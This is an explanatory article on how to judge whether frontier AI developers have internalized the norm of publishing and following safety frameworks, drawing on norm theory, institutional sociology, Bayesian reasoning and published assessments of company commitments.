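# Indicators of internalized safety norms at frontier AI developers

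## Safety frameworks and the idea of a norm that is taken for granted

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will find and manage severe risks from its most capable models. "Frontier" refers to the most advanced general-purpose models at a given time. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began publishing these frameworks in 2023, and at first no law required them to.

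A norm is a shared standard of proper behavior for a given kind of actor. Political scientists say a group has internalized a norm once its members follow it as a matter of course and have stopped arguing about it. It is hard to tell whether AI developers have come to treat safety frameworks this way, partly because the practice is new and partly because a company can publish a framework without following it.

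### What a framework contains

The core of most frameworks is a conditional promise that the company will take a certain protective step if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the first intergovernmental AI safety summit, calls these promises "if-then commitments". The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt.

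A hypothetical company decides that none of its models should be able to guide an amateur through growing a dangerous virus. Before releasing a new model, it recruits forty biology graduates with no laboratory experience, gives half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and asks experts to grade the plans they write. The model crosses the company's threshold if the group using it produces workable plans clearly more often than the other group. The new model does cross it, so the company must add a filter that blocks answers about handling pathogens. It must also move the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run) to servers that only a handful of staff can reach. The company does not release the model until both safeguards are in place.

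Real thresholds look much like this one, though they are usually less precise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects them. It was published by METR, a research organization that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models and introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. In the version METR examined, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI had two levels. A model at "High" needed safeguards before deployment, and a model at "Critical" needed them while it was still in development, whether or not the company planned to release it. Most companies leave it to judgment how much help is significant. Magic and xAI rely heavily on benchmark scores, but Bengio and colleagues point out that the frameworks as a group rarely contain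 the explicit numerical limits on risk that aviation and nuclear power use.

The documents most often address three dangers: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research itself. Their other contents vary more. METR compared twelve of them in December 2025. All twelve had safeguards for deployed models, some form of oversight and a procedure for revising the document, and eleven had measures against the theft of model weights. Only nine had capability thresholds in METR's sense. Nine set conditions for stopping a deployment, and eight set conditions for stopping development. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had both kinds of condition, and Cohere had neither.

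### How frameworks spread

Anthropic released the first version of its safety policy in September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*, an index of companies' policies and their revisions. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The number of signatories had grown to twenty by 7 February 2025, when officials last updated the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

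According to the law firm Freshfields, each signatory company agreed to publish a framework with the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, to explain how it would keep its models below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. Each company also agreed to release the details of its thresholds before the next summit, which France was to host in early 2025.

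That deadline probably explains much of what followed. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the number of companies with a framework had more than doubled that year, to at least twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The figure was still twelve in March 2026, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues last revised *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

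Eight of the twenty signatories had not fully met their commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Several of the six without a framework are Chinese, although seventeen Chinese companies had made a separate set of safety pledges through an industry alliance in December 2024.

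The count may well have risen since March, because publishing a framework is no longer entirely voluntary. California's SB 53 has required one from large frontier developers since January 2026, and the EU Code of Practice calls for one from its signatories. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes similar measures in New York and Illinois.

### Publishing a framework and following it

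The norm is that a frontier developer should publish a safety framework and follow it. Publishing one takes some staff time, and anyone can check the company's website to see whether it has done so. Following the framework can be much more demanding, since a company may have to delay a product, severely limit a feature that customers want, or keep a finished model to itself. These decisions are made in the weeks before a release, mostly out of public view. There is no reason to expect developers to internalize both parts of the norm to the same degree, and publication could become routine while conduct lagged far behind. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for such a gap between what an organization formally adopts and what it does day to day.

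There is some evidence that developers follow their frameworks. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. In doing so they applied their if-then commitments cautiously, since none of them had shown that the danger was real. But this evidence comes from the companies' own reports. Outsiders have rarely assessed whether developers comply with their frameworks. Bengio and colleagues say this is because most frameworks are recent, the companies release little information, and no standard external audit exists.

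AI companies' record on earlier voluntary promises is mildly discouraging. Research that Bengio and colleagues cite found that they had kept these promises unevenly, doing best on labeling AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights. Nearly every framework includes a promise to protect weights, and outsiders can hardly check whether a company has kept it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's comparison of company safety practices, credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. It also describes these frameworks as having "weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. A longer framework shows that a company has published more, but it is only weak evidence that the company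 follows it. If the framework appears just before a legal deadline, it also does not tell us much about whether the company believes in it.

### The life cycle of a norm

The best-known account of how a norm comes to be taken for granted is about states, not companies. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) reviewed research on votes for women, the laws of war and other cases, and argued that successful norms pass through three stages: emergence, cascade and internalization. Different people drive each stage, with different motives and methods, so it matters which stage a norm has reached.

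While a norm is emerging, "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views about how others ought to behave, try to persuade others to adopt it. They name a problem, dramatize it, and try to make a practice that everyone thinks natural look wrong. Finnemore and Sikkink found it hard to explain such people without empathy, altruism or belief in the idea, because they often gain nothing from the work. Norm entrepreneurs also need an organization to speak from, either a campaign group built for the purpose or a standing body with other business, like the World Bank. METR's role in 2023 fits this description fairly well.

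If the entrepreneurs win over enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point and begins to cascade. American campaigners took up women's suffrage at the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, and it took until 1930 for twenty states to adopt it. Some forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years, many without pressure from a movement at home. At this stage the norm spreads through socialization. States that have accepted it, international organizations, and activist networks praise states that conform and shame those that do not, sometimes adding sanctions or rewards. A government may now go along without caring about the norm's purpose, because it wants to look legitimate, because it wants to belong, or because its leaders want others to think well of them.

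Studies of states suggest that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of them have adopted it. Twelve of twenty companies having a framework does not show that frontier developers have passed that threshold, because the twenty had already agreed to adopt one and there is no full list of frontier developers to count against, as there is for states. Finnemore and Sikkink offer a second criterion that is easier to apply to companies, which is whether the adopters include those without whom the norm cannot achieve its purpose. A ban on land mines, for example, needs the countries that make them. By the same reasoning, the absence of a framework at Zhipu or Mistral matters more the closer their models come to the frontier, and a thirteenth framework from a company that trains no dangerous models would matter very little.

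A theory of states can be applied to firms up to a point. Legal scholars had found the same pattern of norm entrepreneurs and cascades within single countries, for instance in how Southern gentlemen in the United States gave up dueling, and activists have long pressed companies directly, as they did over McDonald's foam packaging. Applying the theory's account of motives takes more care, because a state cannot easily leave the society of states, whereas a developer can fall behind, merge or change its business, and it has competitors who gain if it waits. Many norms also never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement failed to reach one, though it had many of the same organizers as the suffrage campaign.

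### Internalization

At the end of a norm cascade, a norm may become so widely accepted that actors conform almost automatically. Finnemore and Sikkink define internalization by this "taken-for-granted" quality. Actors no longer seriously consider whether to comply, and the norm drops out of broad public debate. Norms at this stage are very powerful and hard to see because nobody questions them.

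One of their examples is the immunity of medical personnel in war. In 1859 Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, witnessed the battle of Solferino. Commanders of the time could treat captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils, and Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them that sparing the wounded and those who cared for them was compatible with winning. He helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and the first Geneva Convention wrote the principle into a treaty. The Committee did not then disband. It helped states to teach the new rules to their soldiers, collected reports of violations and made them public. Today hardly anyone debates whether medics should have immunity. (This is a claim about what people regard as proper. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately keep the strength of a norm apart from how often people obey it.)

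They give a smaller example from their own field. *International Organization*, the journal that printed their article, had published only one piece on women or gender in its first fifty years. They doubt that its editors made a point of rejecting the subject, and think it more likely that authors didn't think to write about it. A norm is fully taken for granted when conforming to it draws no comment and hardly anyone thinks of departing from it.

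The motive at this stage is conformity. Law, the professions and bureaucracy have taken over from campaigners, and they sustain the norm after enthusiasm for it has gone.

Writing a norm into law makes it definite. People who all claim to support an unwritten norm may disagree about what it requires. A written rule settles what counts as a violation and who is to respond, so officials can then apply the norm without reopening the argument for it. A norm can become law before or after it is widely accepted. States wrote the protection of medics into a treaty early on, whereas women's suffrage spread rapidly from country to country before any international rule required it.

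People learn norms in their professional training and take them into whatever organization hires them. Medical schools teach that life comes before other things as well as teaching technique, and armies teach that some goals are worth dying for. When governments around the Mediterranean set up new agencies to clean up the sea, ecologists persuaded them to hire other ecologists, and the ecologists' standards prevailed. At the World Bank, by contrast, economists resisted antipoverty projects because they could not quantify many of the benefits, and by their standards a project without numbers was not good economics.

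Professional training shapes policy through bureaucracy. An office staffed by one profession will tend to make decisions that reflect that profession's priorities, year after year, whoever is in charge. In an AI company, the nearest equivalent would be a permanent evaluation team that must approve every release.

Norms come to be taken for granted through habit. Finnemore and Sikkink take this point from an older theory of European integration, which held that officials who met repeatedly over dull technical tasks came to trust one another, then to identify with one another, and eventually to share norms that nobody had set out to create. If that is right, a developer might start running dangerous-capability tests to satisfy a summit pledge or a regulator and, dozens of releases later, find that its engineers would think it odd to ship without them.

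Habits form when people repeat roughly the same thing, though, and safety frameworks are new and have changed often. The practice was only about three years old at the end of 2026, and by November of that year Anthropic's policy, the oldest of the frameworks, had been through nine versions in METR's index. A statute can make publishing a framework routine fairly quickly, since anyone who looks for a missing document will notice its absence. Following the framework depends on what happens inside the company when an evaluation team reports a bad result a week before launch. The team's training, and everyone else's habit of waiting for its answer, may well matter more then than the statute does.

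## How to tell a taken-for-granted norm from a widespread one

Outsiders almost never see what happens inside an AI company in the week before a launch. They have to infer what people there regard as normal from published documents, statutes, job titles, press statements and the occasional delayed product. But a company can produce nearly all of these signs without having internalized any safety norms.

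### Praise, blame and silence

Norms can't be observed directly, but they carry a sense of what one ought to do, so people who depart from them tend to explain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that these explanations give researchers a lot of evidence to study. Their example is the United States, which repeatedly explained in the 1990s why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea. Without an emerging norm against mines, American officials would have had no reason to raise the subject.

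People praise conformity to a norm while it is spreading. Once they take the norm for granted, conformity draws no comment, but violations still draw disapproval. Airlines don't issue press releases saying that their pilots have licenses, but there would be an outcry if a pilot flew without one. By this test, if a company announces its safety framework in a blog post and is congratulated for it, the norm of having one is still spreading, even if the company is sincere.

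Silence about a practice is weak evidence that it is a taken-for-granted norm, because people are also silent about things they don't care about. Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, gives the example of Americans drinking coffee in the morning. People expect it, but nobody shames an adult who skips it, so it is a routine and not a norm. On this account, a norm needs an actor, an action, and a shared sense that the actor ought to do it, all specific enough to identify a violator.

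"AI should be safe" fails this requirement because it doesn't specify whom it applies to. "Frontier developers ought to publish a safety framework" passes easily. "Frontier developers ought to follow their frameworks" is somewhere in between, because honest people can disagree about whether the same test results show that a company followed its framework. Vague thresholds weaken the company's commitment and make the norm harder to observe.

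Whether disapproval is evidence of a taken-for-granted norm depends on who disapproves. Campaign groups criticize AI companies all the time, so one more complaint from them is weak evidence of what the industry regards as proper. Charli Carpenter, writing on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, raised a similar point about a study of American interrogation policy after 2001, which inferred that the norm against torture was weakening partly from the American public's apathy. Carpenter thought the reaction of other governments would have been a better indicator, because the norm is partly about a state's standing among states. For safety frameworks, the corresponding audience is other developers and the engineers who move between them. If researchers at a rival lab are embarrassed for a colleague whose employer skips an evaluation, that is better evidence of a taken-for-granted norm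 than an open letter is.

A law can exist without a corresponding norm. Jurkovich notes that writing a right to health into a treaty does not automatically create a norm of providing health care, even among the states that ratified it. Many drivers pay parking fines without feeling that they did anything wrong, and a company could view a penalty for a late safety document the same way.

### How common a practice is, and how legitimate

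In *Ubiquity and Legitimacy* (2011), Jeannette Colyvas and Stefan Jonsson argued that how common a practice is and how legitimate it is can vary independently. They objected that sociologists, in decades of research on how practices spread between organizations, had often treated a practice that had spread as one that had taken root.

Common and rare practices can each be legitimate or illegitimate. Outside audits of large public companies are common and legitimate. Routing profits through tax havens is common among multinationals, but many people consider it disreputable. A constitutional court is legitimate but rare, since a country needs only one. Paying workers in tokens that they can spend only at the company store is now rare and has almost no legitimacy.

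A count of published frameworks measures only how common they are, so it cannot distinguish a practice that is taken for granted, such as the audit, from one that is merely widespread, such as the tax haven. In their review *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017) concluded that studies of how practices spread do little to show that anyone has fully institutionalized them.

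A norm can be widespread without being taken for granted, partly because organizations adopt the same practices for different reasons. In 1983, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell listed three pressures that make organizations alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others an organization depends on, such as a large customer that buys only from certified suppliers. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when managers who don't know what to do copy a firm that looks successful. Normative pressure comes from a belief, often rooted in professional training, that the practice is right. Only normative pressure closely resembles internalization, but any of the three could lead a company to publish a safety framework on its website.

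Copying can also lead to more copying. Suppose the managers of a new AI company are unsure whether a safety framework is worth the trouble. They see that a dozen competitors have one, assume those competitors had good reasons, and write their own. As the number of frameworks grows, each new adopter relies less on its own judgment, so the thirteenth framework is much weaker evidence of what developers believe than the second was.

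The answer also depends on what one measures. Rachel Ashworth and colleagues studied British public organizations and found high conformity when they measured whether each organization complied with the pressure on it, but much lower conformity when they measured whether the organizations were converging on a common practice. Safety frameworks might well show the same split. Every company could comply with a rule to publish its thresholds while the thresholds themselves stayed as different as before.

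### Decoupling

The idea of decoupling owes most to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organizations often adopt departments, written policies and reporting lines because the law, public opinion, the professions and the courts' ideas of negligence all treat these as things a proper organization has. Theorists at the time assumed that companies have them because they help to coordinate the work. In Meyer and Rowan's view, adopting them shows responsibility and makes the organization more likely to survive, whether or not they help the work.

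This creates a problem for managers when the expected structure interferes with the work, or when different audiences expect incompatible things. They solve it by keeping the structure and letting the work go on as before. An AI company might set up a risk committee with an impressive charter and quarterly meetings, while its product teams release something every two weeks. Nobody has to lie about the committee, because it does review what reaches it, even though most releases never do.

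Decoupled organizations do little inspection because it would expose the gap between policy and practice. They rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing the job their title implies. Boxenbaum and Jonsson conclude from this that a decoupled organization will try to avoid scrutiny, or at least to control it.

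That corollary gives a usable test. If a company's framework were for show, it would take a large risk by letting an outside body choose which evaluations to examine, read the internal record of a release decision, and publish its findings without the company's approval. It could avoid that risk by picking its own auditor and editing the report. Openness is therefore fairly strong evidence against decoupling. Secrecy is only weak evidence for it, because AI developers have respectable reasons to keep outsiders away from some material, including trade secrets and test results that would be useful to someone trying to build a biological weapon.

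Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, found a contradiction in Meyer and Rowan's argument and questioned whether a structure decoupled from practice is institutionalized at all. People take an institutionalized structure for granted as effective and necessary, and if they believed that about a structure, they would act on it. It is also hard to see why having a risk committee would keep impressing anyone if everyone knows it changes nothing, a problem Tolbert and Zucker called an unanswered riddle.

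One possible answer is that decoupling doesn't always last. Lauren Edelman found that American employment equity laws led organizations to change their formal structure and later their practice, though the organizations had much influence over what compliance meant. Even when a company sets up an office for appearances, some of the people in it will take the job seriously. So a gap between framework and conduct in 2026 would show that developers had not yet internalized the norm of following their frameworks, but not that they never will.

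### Civil service reform in American cities

Tolbert and Zucker had already tried to measure the change from useful innovation to accepted practice. Their 1983 study, *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, tracked how American cities adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. These rules made cities hire and promote officials by examination and formal procedure instead of political favor. Many campaigners for the rules came from elite families that had lost local office to political machines backed by immigrants, so the reform had practical uses in some cities that it lacked in others.

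The design depends on this variation. If a city adopts civil service rules to solve a problem of its own, features associated with that problem, such as the size of the city or of its immigrant population, should predict adoption. If it adopts them because they have become part of what a proper city has, those features should no longer predict adoption. Tolbert and Zucker also separated cities in states that legally required the reform from cities in states that let them choose.

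Cities adopted the rules quickly where state law required them and slowly elsewhere. Among cities that were not required to adopt them, the reasons for doing so appear to have changed. Before about 1915, a city's characteristics predicted whether it would adopt the rules, but afterwards they no longer did. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the later cities were responding to the reform's growing legitimacy.

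The study infers legitimacy from the disappearance of a correlation, which could have other causes. Late adopters may simply have copied their neighbors. The study also measures only adoption, so a city that passed a civil service ordinance but kept giving jobs to the mayor's friends would still count as an adopter.

There are far too few frontier AI developers for the same statistics, but one can use the same reasoning. The most informative adopters are those with no particular reason to adopt, such as a developer that never signed the Seoul commitments, sells nothing to governments and is not covered by any law on the subject. Tolbert and Zucker later recommended running such tests only where nobody with power is trying to compel adoption, or else comparing voluntary adopters with compelled ones. Large American developers could choose whether to publish a framework until January 2026, when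 SB 53 came into force. Evidence of voluntary adoption now has to come from before that date, from companies the laws do not cover, or from things companies do beyond what the laws require.

The 1994 paper also describes how a practice becomes fully institutionalized. An organization first develops the practice to deal with a problem of its own. Advocates then turn it into a general solution, and it spreads to organizations that have little in common. Many practices get this far and then fade. The paper's examples are quality circles (small groups of workers who meet to improve production) and sensitivity training for managers. Fully institutionalized practices, such as tenure in American universities or the drinks service on a flight, have spread to almost everyone concerned and have outlasted the people who introduced them. New members find the practice already in place and take it for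 granted.

Staff turnover can help show whether a norm is taken for granted. A commitment that depends on a particular founder or head of safety is not yet institutionalized, and the best time to check is after that person leaves. At the end of 2026, most safety frameworks were too new to have been through such a departure more than once.

Tolbert and Zucker thought a practice would probably need three things to last: little organized opposition, continued support from advocates, and a clear link to the results people want. The third is hard for safety frameworks to show, because if a framework works, a catastrophe does not happen, and nobody can point to it. Tolbert and Zucker warned that where results are hard to demonstrate, organizations tend to drop an old practice when a promising new one comes along. Even a fully institutionalized practice can decline if circumstances change enough,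 as school health officers did after various vaccines arrived.

Researchers have acknowledged that the field's measures were poor and suggested combining several. One method is to ask people directly whether they think a practice is necessary and how sure they are. Another is to examine how people wrote about the practice at the time. For safety frameworks, a survey of engineers at several developers would be more useful than another comparison of the documents.

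### Measuring a norm's strength

Being taken for granted is a matter of degree, and Jeffrey Legro's *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) proposes a scale with three measures of a norm's strength. Specificity is how clearly the norm sets out what people may and may not do. Durability is how long it has lasted and how well it has withstood challenges. Concordance is how widely the parties accept it, judging by what they say to one another and what they sign.

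A safety framework with a numerical threshold and a named person who must act on it scores higher on specificity than one that calls for "appropriate safeguards". Durability is necessarily low for so young a practice, and it can rise only if the practice survives some trouble. Concordance is easy to overestimate, because a company gives up almost nothing by signing a joint statement at a summit. Companies appealing to the norm in documents they did not write for the public, such as contracts with one another, would be more convincing evidence.

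Legro's own results give reason not to infer behavior from these measures alone. He used them to study restraint in the Second World War, when the great powers refrained from using poison gas against one another but sank merchant ships without warning. He found that the culture of the military organizations explained their conduct better than the strength of the norms did. A navy built around submarine attacks on trade was likely to make them, whatever rules its government had accepted. Similarly, an AI company built around releasing products quickly might disregard even a clear framework.

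### Arguments about a norm

The tests so far rely on the idea that people stop arguing about a norm once they have internalized it. García Iommi (2019) argues in *Norm internalisation revisited*, with the prohibition of torture as the main case, that people go on contesting internalized norms. On this view, a norm is internalized when it is formally valid, the people it concerns recognize it, and it makes sense within their culture. Unlike Finnemore and Sikkink's definition, this one does not require people to obey almost automatically. It also allows for a norm to regress because it becomes obsolete, changes, or is replaced by another.

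If García Iommi is right, Anthropic's frequent revisions of its policy are not by themselves evidence against internalization. Building codes change every few years, and people don't take this as a sign that architects doubt the need for safe buildings. Last year's evaluation may be useless for this year's model, so a framework that never changed would be more worrying.

Not every argument about a norm is harmless, though. In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish disputes over how a norm applies to a case from disputes over whether it is valid at all. Two officers who argue over whether a particular truck counts as an ambulance both accept that they must not shoot at ambulances, and their argument may even make the rule clearer. An officer who says that modern war has made the protection of ambulances obsolete is disputing the rule itself.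 Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect widespread disputes about validity to weaken a norm, whereas disputes about application often leave it intact or stronger.

Duck of Minerva's *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* argues that people who reject a norm confirm that it exists, since they would not push back against something they could ignore. That seems right, but it offers little reassurance to anyone relying on the norm. Carpenter makes a related point about governments. A government that tortures prisoners but denies doing so has violated the norm against torture, while one that openly claims the right to torture has challenged the norm itself, which may do more damage.

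The distinction makes some revisions to safety frameworks quite easy to classify. A company that replaces a multiple-choice biology test with a laboratory trial because its models now get every question right is disputing how the norm applies. It would be disputing the norm itself if it announced that no company can realistically hold back a model while its competitors don't.

The hard cases fall between these. For example, a company might find that its new model is about to cross a threshold, decide that the threshold was badly drawn, and raise it the week before release. Formally, this revises how the framework applies, and the company may be sincere. But if the company raises every threshold its models reach, the framework constrains nothing, and the company has abandoned the norm without disputing it. One such revision is ambiguous, but a series that always loosened the limits just before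 a launch would clearly show that the company had abandoned the norm.

Sorting disputes in this way also assumes that everyone knows what the norm is. Some theorists hold that the meaning of norms is never stable, and *Contestation ‘all the way down’?* (2016) identifies this view as a basic challenge to the usual picture of norms as shared understandings. For example, replacing a promise to stop with a promise to publish a risk report challenges the core of the norm "stop when the model crosses the threshold" but changes only a detail of the norm "manage severe risks responsibly". Observers who pick the broad version will hardly ever find a violation, so it is better to define the norm narrowly and in advance.

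### Rival explanations for each sign

Tolbert and Zucker complained that different theories of organizations often predict the same outcome, so observing that outcome doesn't show which theory is right. The candidate signs of internalization have the same problem. Each can also be explained without assuming that anybody has absorbed the norm, so the useful observations are those we would expect under one explanation but not the other.

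| Candidate sign | What internalization predicts | Cheaper explanation that predicts the same sign | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developers publish a framework | New developers publish one unprompted and without fanfare | A summit pledge, imitation, or a legal duty | Companies with no pledge and no legal duty publish one too |
| A law or official code requires frameworks | Companies see the rule as a description of what they do already | Companies comply to avoid penalties | Companies do more than the rule requires, and carry on if it weakens |
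| A company publishes a separate compliance framework | It matches the operating framework | Lawyers wrote the least that the law allows | Staff use it in real release decisions |
| Companies have safety teams, auditors and board committees | Their approval is an ordinary step in every release | The posts display responsibility to outsiders | The people in these posts can stop a release, and the posts outlast the founders |
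| Investors, customers and insurers ask about frameworks | They ask as a matter of routine and act on the answers | Form-filling, or worry about lawsuits | Prices, terms or orders change when a company departs from its framework |
| Other developers criticize a breach | They would expect the same criticism themselves | Rivals are scoring points | The critics keep the same commitment when it costs them something |
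| A company revises its framework | The argument is about how to apply it | The company is loosening a rule that it is about to break | The timing and direction of the changes over several revisions |
| Costly adherence | The company keeps the commitment with little internal debate | The product was not ready, a leader felt strongly, or the publicity was worth it | Records from the time show that the framework decided the matter, and it happens again under other leaders |

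Several of the observations that distinguish a taken-for-granted norm from a widespread one are hard to make from outside a company, because internal records rarely become public without a lawsuit, a leak or an unusually candid report. Other observations are possible only when the right situation arises. Nobody can learn how a developer behaves when following its framework requires a substantial sacrifice until it faces that choice, and a company whose models have never come near a threshold has not yet been tested.

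A norm is shared by a group, so one conscientious company doesn't show that the industry has internalized one. A developer may keep a painful promise because its chief executive is frightened of the technology. That would be good evidence about the chief executive, but little evidence about the industry until other companies did the same.

### How much a sign should change one's mind

The table sorts the signs but does not weigh them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, offers a way to do this. What counts is how much more likely a sign would be if developers had internalized the norm than if they had not. Writing *I* for internalization and *S* for the sign:

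P(*I* | *S*) = P(*S* | *I*) P(*I*) / [P(*S* | *I*) P(*I*) + P(*S* | not *I*) P(not *I*)]

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose someone starts out 20% confident that frontier developers have internalized the norm of following their frameworks. It may help to picture a hundred industries, in twenty of which companies have internalized such a norm.

Now this person learns that the developers have published frameworks. Publication is very likely if they have internalized the norm, say 0.95, but nearly as likely if they have not, say 0.90, because summit pledges and legal deadlines also encourage it. Of the hundred imaginary industries, 19 of the 20 with an internalized norm publish, and so do 72 of the other 80. Since 19 out of these 91 is about 21%, the frameworks raise the person's confidence by only one percentage point.

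Suppose instead that the evidence is costly adherence, which has a probability of 0.8 if developers have internalized the norm and 0.2 if they have not. Of the twenty industries that have internalized the norm, 16 show costly adherence, as do 16 of the eighty that have not. Half of the industries that show it have internalized the norm, so confidence rises from 20% to 50%.

With the same numbers, if keeping the commitment becomes expensive and the developers break it, that leaves 4 of the twenty industries and 64 of the eighty, and confidence that the norm is taken for granted drops to about 6%. Such a test is informative whether or not the developers keep the commitment, whereas publishing a framework provides little evidence.

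This result depends on the 0.2, the assumed probability that a developer that had not internalized the norm would still appear to keep a costly commitment. That number would be easy to get wrong, because companies delay products for many reasons and prefer to cite the flattering ones. If the probability were 0.5, the same evidence would raise confidence only to about 29%. Judging a real case is therefore mostly a matter of finding out what else could explain the delay.

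Another mistake is to count one piece of evidence several times. Suppose a developer publishes a framework, appoints an official to report safety incidents, and sets up a channel for whistleblowers, and that each of these is twice as likely if the norm is internalized. Someone who treated them as independent would double the odds three times and raise their confidence from 20% to 67%. But if a single statute requires all three, a company that complies with one part will probably comply with the rest, so the second and third signs add almost nothing. Counting the three as one sign brings confidence to 33%. Even that is too high if the company would have obeyed the statute whatever it believed, because the three signs together then raise confidence by only about a percentage point, roughly as much as publication did.

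## What systematic assessments of frameworks and company practice have found

Beyond counting frameworks, several research groups have scored many companies by a single method. Their scores mean different things depending on the evidence used. A framework shows what a company has promised, and its public disclosures show what it says it has done. What a company does is harder to study because it requires records of decisions, which outsiders have rarely had.

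### Promises to the White House

The best historical baseline is the set of eight commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first framework. The commitments ranged from testing models for dangerous abilities to labeling AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the promises. They searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence of each. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores. The whole group settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from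 vague wording, since nobody had specified, for example, what a company must do to protect children.

Companies satisfied 53.3% of the indicators on average, and the median was 50%. OpenAI satisfied the most, with 25 of the 30, and Apple the fewest, with 4. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also serves as marketing, but only 5 reported the results of safety evaluations.

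Companies appeared to do best on labeling AI-generated content, averaging 92%, but many got full marks only because they made no image or audio models. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging either 17% or 23% depending on Palantir's score, which Wang and colleagues count as zero in their introduction but as full marks in their tables.

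The study scored companies on what they disclosed, although only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent security that it never discusses would score the same as a company with none. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta got its point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

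The scores allow a rough version of Tolbert and Zucker's test of whether an organization's characteristics predict what it adopts. At the end of 2024, a company's characteristics still predicted its score quite well. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. These gaps suggest that the promised practices were not yet standard across the industry. The evidence is only suggestive because some of the later signatories hardly develop models themselves, so commitments about model weights made little sense for them.

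### What the frameworks promise

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has scored the text of all twelve published frameworks. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them and setting limits, reducing them, and governing the process. A framework can score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

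Scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. This hypothetical company would describe its security measures in as much detail as Amazon, retest its models on Anthropic's schedule, and write out threat scenarios as Meta does. It would score 54%, three times the median, so the typical company's commitments are much weaker than the best ones already written across the industry. All twelve companies have kept the promise to publish, but they differ greatly in how much they have committed to. Ashworth and colleagues found the same pattern among British public organizations.

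The frameworks also score poorly on specificity, one of Legro's measures of a norm's strength. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds. No company scored more than 10% on numerical standards for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help.

All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, so none of their frameworks provides this particular evidence against decoupling. The zeros don't prove that the frameworks are merely symbolic, since a company could allow independent publication without having promised it.

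SaferAI's method checks whether a framework contains a commitment but not whether the commitment is any good, so a company could score well for a clear threshold that it had set far too high. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for a version from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026 with one that dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

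A high score may also reflect promises that are easy to make, such as promising to halt a model that the company is nowhere near being able to build. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Perhaps these leading developers have something to learn from the companies that outscored them, but SaferAI suggests that the scores could also be because companies with less capable models face less pressure to implement what they write.

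### Grades from an expert panel

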